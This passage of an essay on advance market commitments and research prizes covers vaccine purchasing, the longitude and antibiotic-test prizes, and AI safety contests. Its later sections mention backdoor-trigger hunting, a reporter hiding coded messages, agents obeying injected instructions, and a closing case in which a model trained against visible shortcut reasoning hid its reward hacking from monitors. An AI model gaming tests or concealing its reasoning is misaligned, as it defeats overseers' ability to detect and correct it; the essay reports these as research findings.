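The evaluations support this conclusion about research. When the donors chose pneumococcus in 2006, GSK's and Pfizer's new vaccines were both in late development, and they arrived about when the companies had always expected. The final evaluation also found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated work on any other vaccine. One Indian company, Panacea Biotec, said the announcement had led it to prioritize its own vaccine, but by 2015 it had completed only the first phase of trials in children. The Serum Institute did develop a vaccine, but it had grants and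 technical help from the Gates Foundation, so its success was at least partly due to push funding. The commitment's clearest technical result was the four-dose vials that GSK and Pfizer each developed, which take up less space in a clinic's refrigerator.

Stan writes in *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* that the programme brought forward both the development and the distribution of the vaccine by around five years. The rotavirus comparison somewhat supports the claim about distribution, but no good evidence supports the claim about development.

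The designers defend their choice of a nearly finished vaccine by saying they wanted to find out quickly whether the mechanism could increase supply. That is fair, but it means the best-known advance market commitment was not really a test of whether such a promise can lead to an invention.

MSF also objected to the price. GSK and Pfizer received 82 percent of the fund, while the Serum Institute got 5 percent for a vaccine it was willing to sell for about $2 a dose. GSK and Pfizer both bid the maximum of $3.50 in the first two rounds, and by 2019 even Pfizer's lowest price had fallen only to $2.90.

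Dalberg gives this complaint some support. It assumed the companies needed a return of 10 to 20 percent a year to take part, and in most of its scenarios they earned at least that much. One company's production costs may have been two-thirds lower than the other's. The designers feared depending on one supplier, so they set a single ceiling high enough to attract both. Dalberg estimated that this raised the ceiling by 30 to 40 percent. A low-cost company that sold 750 million doses at $3.50 could have earned an adequate return without any subsidy.

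Kremer and colleagues reply that setting the price too low would have been a much worse mistake than setting it too high. A dose saves about 0.063 years of healthy life on average. Cutting the price from $3.50 to $2 would have freed $1.50 a dose for other health programmes. If those programmes save a year of healthy life for $1,638, then $1.50 buys about 0.0009 years, roughly a seventieth of the dose's benefit. The lower price would therefore have been better only if the chance of the companies rejecting it was below about 1.5 percent.

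This argument depends heavily on what else the donors could have bought. If they could have saved a year of healthy life for $150 elsewhere, the lower price would have been worth trying unless the risk of refusal exceeded 25 percent. The three economists concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50. The donors therefore probably overpaid one of the two suppliers, but they knew too little about costs to find out safely which price would keep both.

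### Capacity, invention and carbon removal

A sponsor who wants capacity knows roughly what it is buying, so it can write a detailed specification, look at trial results and divide the work among several suppliers. A sponsor who wants an invention can do much less of this, and its payment also has to cover failed attempts. If each attempt costs $100 million and one in five succeeds, a company needs to expect at least $500 million from a success to justify trying. The 2005 report that turned Kremer's idea into a practical plan estimated that an early-stage vaccine would need $3 billion, twice what the donors spent on pneumococcus. Reserving part of the fund for later suppliers also causes more trouble when the sponsor wants an invention, because it reduces the reward for the first company to succeed.

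A distant invention is also more likely to meet the specification and still be useless. To guard against this, Kremer and his co-authors suggest asking users to pay a small part of the price. They give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineering has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Nobody would pay even a token amount for it, so the donors would owe nothing.

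In 2022, Frontier, a group of companies led by the payments firm Stripe, applied the idea to another field by promising to spend $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Stan notes that buyers had previously spent only about $30 million on carbon removal in total. Frontier is closer to paying for invention than the vaccine donors were, since most of the removal methods were new and very expensive. It combines push and pull funding by paying some young companies in advance for small amounts and signing larger contracts that pay on delivery. It also has a common unit to buy, the tonne of carbon dioxide, which AI safety lacks.

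### Proposals for an AI safety commitment

In 2026 some writers on AI safety funding proposed an advance market commitment for AI safety. Donors would top up the price when AI laboratories used approved interpretability tools, outside audits or secure computing clusters. A comment under Stan's post mentions a group considering a commitment for AI safety "credits". No one appears to have published a full specification or raised the money.

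Companies that sell to AI laboratories do face hold-up. An outside company that builds a tool for examining the inner workings of the most advanced models might have five serious customers, each able to build its own version. Much of the work would go into fitting the tool to one laboratory's systems, and that work would be worth little elsewhere. Once the company has spent the money, the laboratory can offer a low price and wait for the company to accept it.

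The three products differ greatly, however. Audits are limited mainly by capacity, because each one takes scarce specialists weeks of work. A sponsor could specify how deep an audit must go, from a brief check of one system to continuous inspection that allows for the possibility of deception. But governments already do some of this work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. A subsidy would add most where those tests don't reach, such as at smaller developers or on models that a company uses only internally.

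Secure computing is the closest match to a vaccine factory. Donors might want data centres where outside researchers could study a model in detail without being able to copy it. These would be expensive to build and hard to sell for any other purpose, and a sponsor could hire professional hackers to test them. However, laboratories already want to protect their models from theft, so donors might pay for security that the laboratories would have bought themselves.

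An interpretability tool is software, so extra copies cost almost nothing to produce. A commitment for interpretability would therefore have to spur invention rather than production, and the pneumococcal case gives little reason to expect that it would. Developers may also have a commercial reason to buy tools that make their models more trustworthy, since FAS's *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* warns that unreliable systems could slow the use of AI in high-stakes settings. But that demand may come too late to pay for research now.

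### A trial specification

The product in this example is a tool that detects unwanted behaviours that training has left hidden in a model. Researchers can test such a tool by implanting behaviours in models, as Anthropic did for AuditBench. An independent laboratory would have to make new test models for every round and keep them secret, because sellers could tune their tools to any public set. All the figures below are invented.

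| Requirement | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Finds the implanted behaviour in at least 28 of 40 test models | Sets a minimum standard |
| False alarms | Reports a behaviour in at most 2 of 20 clean models | Engineers ignore a tool that is often wrong |
| Improvement | Finds at least 8 more behaviours than skilled testers using free tools | Avoids paying for what Petri already does |
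| Range | Passes on models from three developers | Stops a seller from building for one customer |
| Speed | Finishes within five working days | Lets a laboratory act before it releases a model |
| Confidentiality | Runs on the laboratory's own computers and sends no data out | Laboratories will not let a seller copy their models |
| Renewal | Passes a new test every six months | Models change quickly |

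The payments could follow the vaccine formula. Suppose the sponsor expects laboratories to need 40 checks a year for three years and sets aside $60 million. A seller that promises 20 checks a year gets half the fund, paid as $1 million on each of its first 30 checks. Laboratories also pay the seller $300,000 for every check, a price it cannot raise during the contract. If the seller delivers all 60 checks, it earns $18 million from laboratories and $30 million from the sponsor. The subsidy provides more than 60 percent of its revenue, compared with about 19 percent for GSK. The share is larger because this seller still has to invent its product.

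A subsidy that large creates an incentive for fraud, because a laboratory and a friendly seller could arrange pointless checks and share the $1 million. The sponsor could limit the number of subsidised checks per laboratory and count only models that the laboratory actually uses or releases. It could also occasionally include a test model with an implanted behaviour and withhold payment if the seller missed it. The laboratory's $300,000 would be weak evidence that it valued the tool, since the sum is trivial for a company such as OpenAI. Its willingness to give the seller access and engineers' time would be better evidence.

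The vaccine programme also suggests getting firm orders from AI laboratories in advance. GSK and Pfizer could afford to build factories based on a forecast, but a start-up could not easily borrow against one. Gavi also says its demand forecasts for the vaccine were consistently too high, and that it lost some of the manufacturers' trust as a result. Three or four laboratories could instead sign contracts to buy a minimum number of checks from any tool that passed. A small seller would probably still need a grant to reach the first test, much as the Serum Institute did.

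Speed would matter more for AI tools than it did for vaccines. The pneumococcal commitment took four years to go from a published plan to signed legal agreements, and its supply contracts lasted ten years. A specification for an AI tool might be out of date within one year, so the sponsor would have to settle the terms in a few months and allow for changes to the test.

### Outside sellers and laboratories' own methods

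An advance market commitment suits a company that wants to sell to every laboratory but is unsure whether they will pay. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, might be one. The company can keep its know-how, because its customers can use the results of the check without learning how the tool works. The sponsor is also less likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway, at least if it can see that investors won't fund it.

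An advance market commitment for AI safety would do much less to make a laboratory release its own methods. MSF complained, among other things, that the vaccine programme did not require GSK or Pfizer to teach other manufacturers how to make their vaccines. The two companies supplied the doses, kept the know-how and collected most of the fund. A laboratory could likewise take the subsidy for a monitoring service without revealing how it built the monitor.

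Many rivals would refuse to use such a service anyway, because they would have to let a competitor's software examine their models. A training method is even harder to sell this way, because the laboratory would have to work inside its rival's training process or hand over the method. A commitment of this size would pay too little to persuade it to do either. In the earlier three-laboratory example, release cost the inventor $5 billion in lost advantage, about a hundred times the $48 million that a seller could earn under the trial specification.

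A laboratory might agree to transfer a less valuable tool to an outside company, as Anthropic did when it gave Petri to Meridian Labs. The commitment could then pay the new owner to maintain the tool and adapt it to other laboratories' systems. The commitment could also indirectly weaken a laboratory's case for secrecy, since the laboratory would have little left to protect if an outside company began selling a tool as good as its secret one.

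## Prizes for medical tests and for longitude

An inducement prize pays out all at once, unlike an advance market commitment, so the sponsor's wording of the goal and the choice of judges matter a great deal.

### Harrison's watch

In the early eighteenth century, sailors could work out their latitude from the sun or stars but had no reliable way to find their longitude. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to within one degree after a voyage to the West Indies, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree, or 30 nautical miles. The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea". Commissioners, later called the Board of Longitude, would decide whether a method qualified.

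One method was to carry a clock that kept the time of the home port. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so half a degree corresponds to two minutes. On a six-week voyage, the clock could therefore gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day. John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, spent about thirty years on the problem and built three large clocks before he made a watch that was accurate enough.

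By Harrison's reckoning, the watch was five seconds off when it reached Jamaica in January 1762, after 81 days. The Board was not satisfied, because Harrison had not declared beforehand how much the watch normally gained or lost each day, and nobody knew Jamaica's longitude precisely enough to check the result. A second trial, to Barbados in 1764, settled the question of accuracy. The watch was 39 seconds off after 47 days, which put the ship's calculated position within ten nautical miles of its true one.

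The Board accepted this result but doubted that a single watch counted as a method. The watch had taken years to build, it might have been accurate by luck, and no other watchmaker knew how it worked. In 1765 Parliament passed a new law that gave Harrison half the reward for explaining the watch and handing over his timekeepers. He would get the other half only once others had shown they could make them. Harrison thought Parliament was changing the terms after he had met them. He also distrusted Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, who sat on the Board and had long promoted a rival method based on the position of the moon.

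Harrison explained the watch to a panel of experts and received £10,000, but the Board never paid the second half or formally awarded him the top prize. In 1773, when he was 80, Parliament voted him another £8,750 after he appealed to King George III. With £4,315 in earlier payments towards his work, he had received £23,065, which was more than the top prize.

It was reasonable to ask whether others could make the watch, because a navy needs hundreds of timekeepers, but Parliament should have raised the question in 1714. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall finished a copy in 1769, and James Cook praised it after taking it on his second voyage. But the copy cost about £500, and most ships had to wait for simpler designs from other makers. LSE's *Innovation by design* concludes that the prize worked, because it drew scientists to the problem and produced a solution whose principles are still in use.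 The prize money alone might not have been enough, since Longitude Prize's *Prize Rules* (2014), written for a modern prize of the same name, attribute the original's success partly to the grants that supported Harrison while he worked.

### The Rockefeller Foundation's test

In 1993 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap, rapid and simple test for gonorrhoea or chlamydia. Antibiotics can cure both, but many people who have them notice no symptoms, and clinics in poor countries often have no laboratory. *Rapid tests for sexually transmitted infections (STIs)* (2006), by Peeling, Holmes and colleagues, reports that nobody claimed the prize and the foundation withdrew it in 1998. Meanwhile, companies developed very sensitive laboratory tests for rich countries.

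The prize was probably too small. In a 2003 survey of the diagnostics industry, some companies reported spending more than $1 million just to evaluate a product, so a winner could have lost money even if its research had cost nothing.

The terms were also all or nothing, so a useful test that fell slightly short of the specification would have earned as little as a useless one. Peeling and colleagues cite research showing that a rapid test that detects 65 percent of infected people can get more patients treated than a laboratory test that detects 90 percent, if few patients come back for their results. Out of 100 infected women, the rapid test finds 65, and the clinic can treat them all the same day. The laboratory test finds 90, but if only half of them return, the clinic treats 45. The laboratory test gets more women treated only if more than 72 percent return. A prize that required a test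 to detect 80 percent of infected people, for example, would have paid nothing for the 65 percent test or for the work of improving it.

Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because the accuracy a test needs depends on who takes it. Models using data from Benin suggested that a rapid test with a sensitivity of 70 percent could reduce infections among sex workers if it also correctly identified 98 percent of uninfected people. But if a clinic used the same test on 1,000 women of whom only 20 were infected, it would detect 14 of the infections and wrongly tell about 20 uninfected women that they had a sexually transmitted infection. A sponsor could pay part of the prize for a test that suits some patients, or buy the patent on a test that narrowly misses the threshold.

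A much larger prize later produced a gonorrhoea test. In 2020 the US government gave Visby Medical $19 million for a test that takes less than 30 minutes and also shows whether a particular antibiotic will work, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Rapid diagnostic for gonorrhea wins $19 million federal prize competition* (2020). The technology had improved a great deal since 1998, so the larger prize only partly explains the success.

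### The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance

Unnecessary prescriptions help bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. A laboratory takes two or three days to identify an infection and the drugs that will kill it, so doctors often prescribe an antibiotic before they know whether the patient needs one. In 2014 Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked the public to choose one of six problems for a new Longitude Prize, and voters chose antibiotics. The prize offered £8 million for a test that doctors could use on the spot, plus up to £2 million to support promising entrants.

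The rules set out eight criteria, including accuracy, affordability and ease of use anywhere in the world. They set no fixed threshold for accuracy, because the accuracy that doctors need varies between infections. Instead, judges would decide whether a test was accurate enough to change treatment safely. The rules did set a strict time limit, requiring the result to reach whoever was making the treatment decision within 30 minutes of the start of sample collection. Entrants also needed at least three working units of a finished design, ready for clinical trials. The organisers would then test the most promising entries for accuracy and ease of use.

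The prize was meant to close at the end of 2019, but Nesta extended the deadline because teams needed more time. By April 2022 about 50 teams were still competing and none had won. Longitude Prize's *60-minute diagnostic tests tackling antibiotic resistance to be eligible* (2022) announced that if nobody met the 30-minute limit by that September, the judges would accept tests that took up to an hour. Experts had advised that these slower tests would still be very useful to doctors.

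Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, won the £8 million in June 2024 for its PA-100. According to Longitude Prize's *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024), the machine detects bacteria in a urine sample within 15 minutes, then exposes them to several antibiotics in tiny channels and shows within 45 minutes which drugs work. The test would have failed under the original time limit. The organisers were right to relax the limit, but did so more than seven years into the competition. Until then, a team that could have built a good 50-minute test had no reason to enter.

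The prize seems to have influenced the winner. Johan Elf, who founded the company, said his group at Uppsala University had been working on basic science until it heard about the prize and saw a use for its technology. Elf is not a neutral source, but the team entered in 2015, before the company existed. The £8 million came too late to fund the original product, the PA-100, because Sysmex had already launched it in Europe in June 2023, according to a company release in Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management.

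### What became of the winning test

England's health service has been slow to adopt the PA-100. NICE's official guidance, *Point-of-care tests for urinary tract infections to improve antimicrobial prescribing* (2023), called the machine promising but recommended against routine use by family doctors until there was more evidence. NICE had not changed that recommendation by July 2026. An Oxford study of rapid urine tests might provide the evidence, but it is due to run until September 2028, according to the trial register ISRCTN.

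Estimates of the machine's accuracy vary. *Bacteriuria and phenotypic antimicrobial susceptibility testing in 45 min*, its first clinical evaluation, reported that it detected 84 percent of infections of the kind it was designed for and gave almost no false alarms. Murphy, Outteridge and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of a rapid point-of-care urine analyser Sysmex PA-100*, found that it detected only 64 percent of infections at a London clinic. They tested just 22 samples, some outside the machine's intended use, but concluded that a negative result does not reliably rule out an infection.

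The best evidence on prescribing comes from a health centre in Madrid. In *Impact of PA-100 AST System Rapid Antibiotic Susceptibility Test on Antibiotic Prescription*, Martínez-Berganza Asensio, Largo-Rojo and colleagues (2026) assigned women with symptoms of a urinary infection to two groups by the last digit of their identity number. Doctors saw PA-100 results for 114 samples and relied on ordinary methods for the other 85. They prescribed fosfomycin, the standard drug in the area, in 37.7 percent of cases with the machine and 65.9 percent without it. The machine identified 21.5 percent of the infections it detected as resistant to fosfomycin, so many of these changes were probably improvements, though nobody checked whether the patients recovered.

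The prize aimed to reduce unnecessary prescriptions as well as improve the choice of drug. Doctors with the machine also prescribed fewer antibiotics overall, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In 16 cases they prescribed fosfomycin even though the machine had found no infection.

The PA-100's price may limit its use in poor countries. Each test costs about €25, according to a Guardian figure that Pocius cites. Under the prize rules, a test should, where realistic, cost less than the treatment it might save, such as a week's amoxicillin in India for about £1. Even so, the prize helped to create a machine that a review, *Point of care antimicrobial susceptibility testing*, describes as the only approved device of its kind on the market.

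### Money and publicity

More than 250 teams entered the modern Longitude Prize. If each had an equal chance of winning, its expected share of the £8 million was at most £32,000, far less than it costs to develop a medical test. Most teams must have had other reasons to enter, such as future sales, attention from investors or prestige.

The best evidence on how much these other rewards matter comes from English farming. From 1839 to 1939 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual competitions for new machinery, awarding cash and medals. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement prizes and innovation*, matched nearly 2,000 awards and about 15,000 entries with British patents. They found that prizes greatly increased the number of entries and improved the quality of patents from the same period.

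A simple comparison like this could mislead, because a society may offer prizes in fields that are already advancing quickly. But for part of the period, the Society chose its categories by strict rotation, so a type of machine became eligible because its turn had come. The effects were especially strong under this system, which makes it much more likely that the prizes caused them. Prizes may also have drawn inventors away from other useful work. In their working paper, Brunt and colleagues said this could not explain the increase, but in the published version they say it explains part of it.

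The Society gave both cash and medals, so the three economists could compare the two. They found medals particularly effective. A medal was worth little in itself, but a manufacturer could mention it in advertisements as proof that independent judges had tested the machine.

*Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) studies the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London, where winners received medals but no cash. After the exhibition, US patenting rose by about 40 percent more in technologies that had won prizes there than in technologies that had been exhibited without winning. Juries may have recognised technologies that were about to take off, in which case the medals caused only part of this increase. The medals also rewarded finished inventions, so the study mainly shows that publicity can guide later inventors towards a promising field. It cannot show how many people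 would have worked towards a prize announced in advance.

Neither study shows that cash is unimportant. Publicity is valuable to a company trying to impress customers, such as a plough maker. It would have done much less for a company selling cheap tests to clinics that could barely pay for them, so the Rockefeller Foundation needed to offer more money.

### Who owns a winning invention

IPdigIT's *To induce innovation, should we praise the prizes?* (2014) argues that prizes avoid the high prices that come with patents. That is true only if the winner gives up the exclusive right to sell the invention, and many prizes let the winner keep it.

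The modern Longitude Prize let the winner keep all its intellectual property. If the winner did not use those rights within five years, Nesta or Innovate UK, the government agency that helped fund the prize, would get a licence to do so. The winner also had to spend the £8 million on developing and selling its test, though the organisers could waive this if, for example, the winner licensed the technology openly. The organisers encouraged entrants to publish their research data but allowed them to withhold anything commercially sensitive, and everyone who saw an application had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The sponsors therefore paid for a product to reach the market without buying other companies the right to copy it.

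Harrison had to disclose much more. The 1765 law made him explain the watch and hand it over. In 1767 the Board published his description and drawings so that other watchmakers could copy his work, much as France published Daguerre's process in 1839.

A sponsor that insists on free use may drive away the best inventors. An inventor who expects to earn £50 million from a patent won't be tempted to surrender it for an £8 million prize, but would welcome the same prize if they could keep the patent. From the 1750s the Royal Society of Arts in London offered thousands of prizes but for many years refused them to patented inventions. Zorina Khan, an economic historian, matched the prizes with patent records in *Prestige and Profit* and found that inventors of commercially valuable things usually patented them and ignored the prizes, which left the Society with the less valuable inventions. The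 agricultural competitions did not have this problem, because winners could keep their patents and use the award to help sell or license their machines.

### When a prize does better than a grant

A grant-maker has to choose whom to fund before anyone knows what will work. A prize is more useful than a grant when the sponsor can recognise a good result but does not know who might achieve it or how. Few experts in 1714 would have expected a carpenter to solve the longitude problem. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, add that prizes let a sponsor tailor the reward, attract publicity and pay for achievements that nobody could patent.

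The usual objection to prizes is that many teams pay for the same work and only one is paid for it. Some duplication is worthwhile, because any one team may fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt costs £2 million and has an independent 30 percent chance of success, and that a success is worth £100 million to society. If several teams succeed, each is equally likely to win the prize. Teams keep entering as long as their expected winnings cover their costs.

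| Prize | Teams that enter | Chance that at least one succeeds | Total spending by teams | Expected benefit minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8 million | 2 | 51 percent | £4 million | £47 million |
| £18 million | 8 | 94 percent | £16 million | £78 million |
| £30 million | 14 | 99 percent | £28 million | £71 million |

The smallest prize attracts too few teams. The largest attracts six more teams than the middle one, and those six spend £12 million to raise the chance of success by only five percentage points. In practice, a sponsor rarely knows the costs and chances of success well enough to choose the best prize size. In this example, a prize that is somewhat too large does much less harm than one that is much too small.

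The sponsor could instead give eight teams grants of £2 million each. This would cost £16 million, about the same as the £17 million it should expect to pay under the £18 million prize. The grants would work equally well if the sponsor could pick eight good teams and make sure they tried hard. With a prize, the sponsor doesn't have to do either, and it pays nothing if every team fails.

However, a prize requires every team to find £2 million before it has won anything. A large company can do that, but a university group or a start-up often cannot, and investors may be reluctant to back an entry that will probably lose. Small grants to promising entrants can help, though a sponsor may not pick the right ones. The modern Longitude Prize gave seed funding to some teams but not to the eventual winner, according to the Science Museum's *Winner of £8m Longitude Prize will transform fight against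 superbugs*. Harrison, by contrast, relied on advances from the Board for decades.

Entrants also face a version of the hold-up problem in vaccine purchasing, because a sponsor that interprets the terms strictly can get most of the benefit while paying little. *Inventing Prizes* found that administered rewards had several weaknesses in design and practice, perhaps because they did not depend on a market. Even the modern Longitude Prize's rules let the sponsor refine the criteria, withhold the award or end the competition. Sponsors need some of that freedom, since the change to the time limit made the 2024 award possible. But they can keep the power to relax the terms and give up the power to tighten them, and they can let judges with no stake in any entry decide whether a team has won.

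## Prizes offered for AI safety research and the problem of judging them

Funders have offered prizes for AI safety research since at least 2017, mostly in sums that a large AI company would barely notice. An early one, the AI Alignment Prize, ran until 2019. According to LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post, its successive rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. It lacked prestige and took up too much of the organisers' time. Later contests offered more money and clearer tasks:

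| Contest | Money | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | $274,000 paid | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 offered | 99 | 11 third prizes |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 paid | Nearly 100 | 8 prizes |
| Martian's interpretability prize, 2026 | $1 million offered | Unknown | None known |
| AIMO Interpretability Challenge, 2026 | No separate purse stated | Unknown | Workshop on 11 December 2026 |

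### Two contests from 2022

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, asked for ways to make a model report what it knows. Its standard example is a diamond in a guarded room. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the security camera, so the footage still shows the diamond in place. A model that predicts the footage may know that the diamond is gone. The task was to train a second system, the "reporter", to pass on that knowledge. Rewarding answers that people think are right, the obvious method, could produce a reporter that repeats whatever someone watching the footage would believe.

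The Alignment Research Center had listed counterexamples, imaginary situations in which a training scheme would produce a dishonest reporter, and it awarded between $5,000 and $20,000 to a proposal that overcame all of them. Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers helped another AI. The judges objected that the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, and they gave only honourable mentions to proposals with no defence against this. According to the Center's *ELK prize results*, the judges made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The Center had already considered most of the approaches it received, and no winning proposal seems to have come into use.

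Later that year, the Inverse Scaling Prize set a goal that was easier to check. Entrants had to find an important task on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* listed a grand prize of $100,000 and another $150,000 in smaller prizes. One winning task was to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models more often gave the memorized ending instead.

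The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some held back from entrants. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers' paper on the results, 11 entries appeared to show the effect robustly. All 11 received third prizes of $5,000 each, so the contest paid out only about $55,000. The judges had reserved the grand prize for a serious long-term problem and did not find one.

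Google researchers soon reported that performance on some of the winning tasks improved again in even larger models. They revised their paper after one of the organisers objected that they had changed several tasks, for example by adding a worked example that gave the models a hint. A judge who had waited a year would have known better which entries revealed a lasting problem.

### SafeBench and the contests of 2026

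In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, opened SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), with money from Schmidt Sciences. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark measured safety, how much good progress on it would do and how easily testers could evaluate the results. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each.

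SafeBench has the clearest record of practical use. One of its top winners, Cybench, consists of forty professional-level hacking challenges, and Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes had already used it when it won. Another, AgentDojo, tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. Invariant Labs built it with the Swiss university ETH Zurich and released it the year before the award. The contest may have encouraged some of this work, but because AgentDojo was public before it won, the $50,000 prize probably did more to publicize the tool than to get it built.

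Martian, an interpretability company, offered $1 million in grants for promising research and awards for finished work, and took applications until February 2026. It focused on models that write software, because researchers can check whether a program works by running it. Martian listed four weaknesses in current interpretability research: its explanations often fail outside the cases studied, engineers rarely find its tools useful, its successes cover only part of what a model does, and its methods work poorly on the largest models. The money would go to the work that made the most progress on these problems. Entrants could not measure in advance whether they had made enough progress to win, so the results depended heavily on the judges.

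The AIMO Interpretability Challenge has a much more precise goal. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which AI systems solve unseen maths problems. In the interpretability challenge, each team writes a program that examines a model and predicts whether the model solves a given problem robustly or relies on a superficial pattern. The organisers establish the right answer beforehand by altering problems and seeing how the model responds. They run the programs on hidden problems without internet access and rank the programs by accuracy.

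The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* offered participants up to 128 powerful chips for their research, which may be worth more to a university team than a modest cash prize. The olympiad, which has a separate $2.2 million prize fund, now requires participants to provide detailed training reports, an unusual case of a prize paying for know-how.

The Alignment Research Center has also moved towards tasks that a computer can score. Its new contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, offers at least $100,000 in prizes for programs that estimate a neural network's average output by analysing the network instead of running it many times. But a program could score well through careful tuning and teach the Center nothing. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) therefore set aside $30,000 for the methods that most improve understanding,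 which the Center chooses at its discretion. Entrants may use AI to write their programs, but they must disclose this and label any explanation they have not checked.

### The part frontier laboratories played

No frontier laboratory appears to have entered any of these contests as a company, or to have released a withheld method to win one. The winners of the 2022 contest on latent knowledge included DeepMind researchers such as Victoria Krakovna, but the Center listed them as individuals, and they contributed ideas on a theoretical problem. Laboratories have more often supplied the models, the judges or the users. In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding faults in gpt-oss, a model it had released for public download. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports that staff from frontier laboratories helped to organise and judge the contest, which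 drew more than 600 entries.

The prizes were small enough to explain the laboratories' absence. In the earlier example of a technique that cost its inventor $5 billion to release, SafeBench's top prize would have covered 0.001% of the loss.

### Proposals for larger prizes

Oscar Delaney, who led the 2024 review of companies' safety papers, argued in *AI safety prizes* (2026) for more prizes in the parts of the field where judges can recognise success. Delaney considers hardware the most promising because a sponsor can specify in detail what it wants, such as a device that would let a data centre run finished models but not train new ones. Judging methods for controlling untrusted models is harder but still possible. A sponsor might ask for a monitor, built from a weak model, that catches a stronger model's harmful actions with a set reliability and within a set computing budget.

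Delaney also sees some suitable targets in interpretability. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. But interpretability changes so quickly that a prize for a particular approach could become irrelevant within a year. Delaney doubts that anyone could write a precise specification for solving alignment. A sponsor could promise billions of dollars if a diverse panel of researchers agreed that someone had solved it, but that would do little to encourage the many smaller improvements likely to come first.

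Competing teams also have a reason to hide early results and tools from one another. Delaney suggests intermediate prizes for partial results and promising failures, provided the team shares them. These prizes could be a cheap way to obtain records of the failed attempts that published papers tend to leave out.

A more ambitious proposal, also from 2026, sets out how the OpenAI Foundation should spend its money. It recommends first spending a few million dollars on choosing targets, partly through small prizes for ideas. Safety researchers would then put a value on each target, such as $1.2 billion for an automated way of tracing how a model computes its answers. Lawyers and economists would work out which targets they could turn into enforceable terms. Investors could finance promising teams in return for a share of the company, so entrants would not need their own money to start.

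The proposal cites a contest run by XPRIZE, a foundation that holds large technology competitions, as a warning. The organisers added rules partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several finalists then met the published criteria but failed a subjective round of judging, and nobody received the grand prize.

One reader objected that many alignment problems have no reliable way to score solutions, and that where a score exists, AI systems may already be able to raise it on their own. The reply was that prizes suit goals that are explicit but distant, where a partial attempt gives little guidance. That is reasonable, but it leaves a fairly narrow set of targets. The best example offered was a model designed so that researchers could prove mathematically that it has some desirable property.

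U.S. senators and representatives from both parties have backed a bill for government prizes, according to *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Cory Booker's office. The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) would require the National Science Foundation to publish a problem statement, measures of success and a testing procedure for each challenge. Every winner would receive at least $1 million, and awards could exceed $50 million. Companies would have to be incorporated and based in the United States, and individuals would have to be citizens or permanent residents.

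The bill would do less for safety than one might expect from these sums. Safety and interpretability share one of its sixteen categories with privacy, bias and several other topics, so the foundation could run the programme for years without a safety prize. The bill provides no money, though the foundation could accept contributions from other agencies, companies and charities. A laboratory could also win a prize and keep its technique secret, because the bill does not require winners to publish their methods and the existing prize law it relies on prevents the government from acquiring rights in an entrant's invention without written consent.

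### Why a safety score can mislead

A drug trial measures something close to what patients want, such as whether they live longer, and a tumour cannot detect the trial or be trained to do well on a scan. A safety test measures how a model behaves in an artificial situation, which is useful only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. It may not, because developers can train it on tasks like those in the test, or it may recognise the test and behave better during it.

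Google gave a clear example of a misleading measurement in October 2026. When developers reward a model for completing tasks, it often learns shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a set of checks without doing the job. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this often reveals the shortcut. In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning too. The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

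- Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and the total grew by the same 26 percent as the telltale features, it would have taken about 11 without mentioning them at the start and 46 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably risen by a quarter. A prize for reducing openly discussed shortcuts would have rewarded Google for a model that had become worse and harder to supervise.

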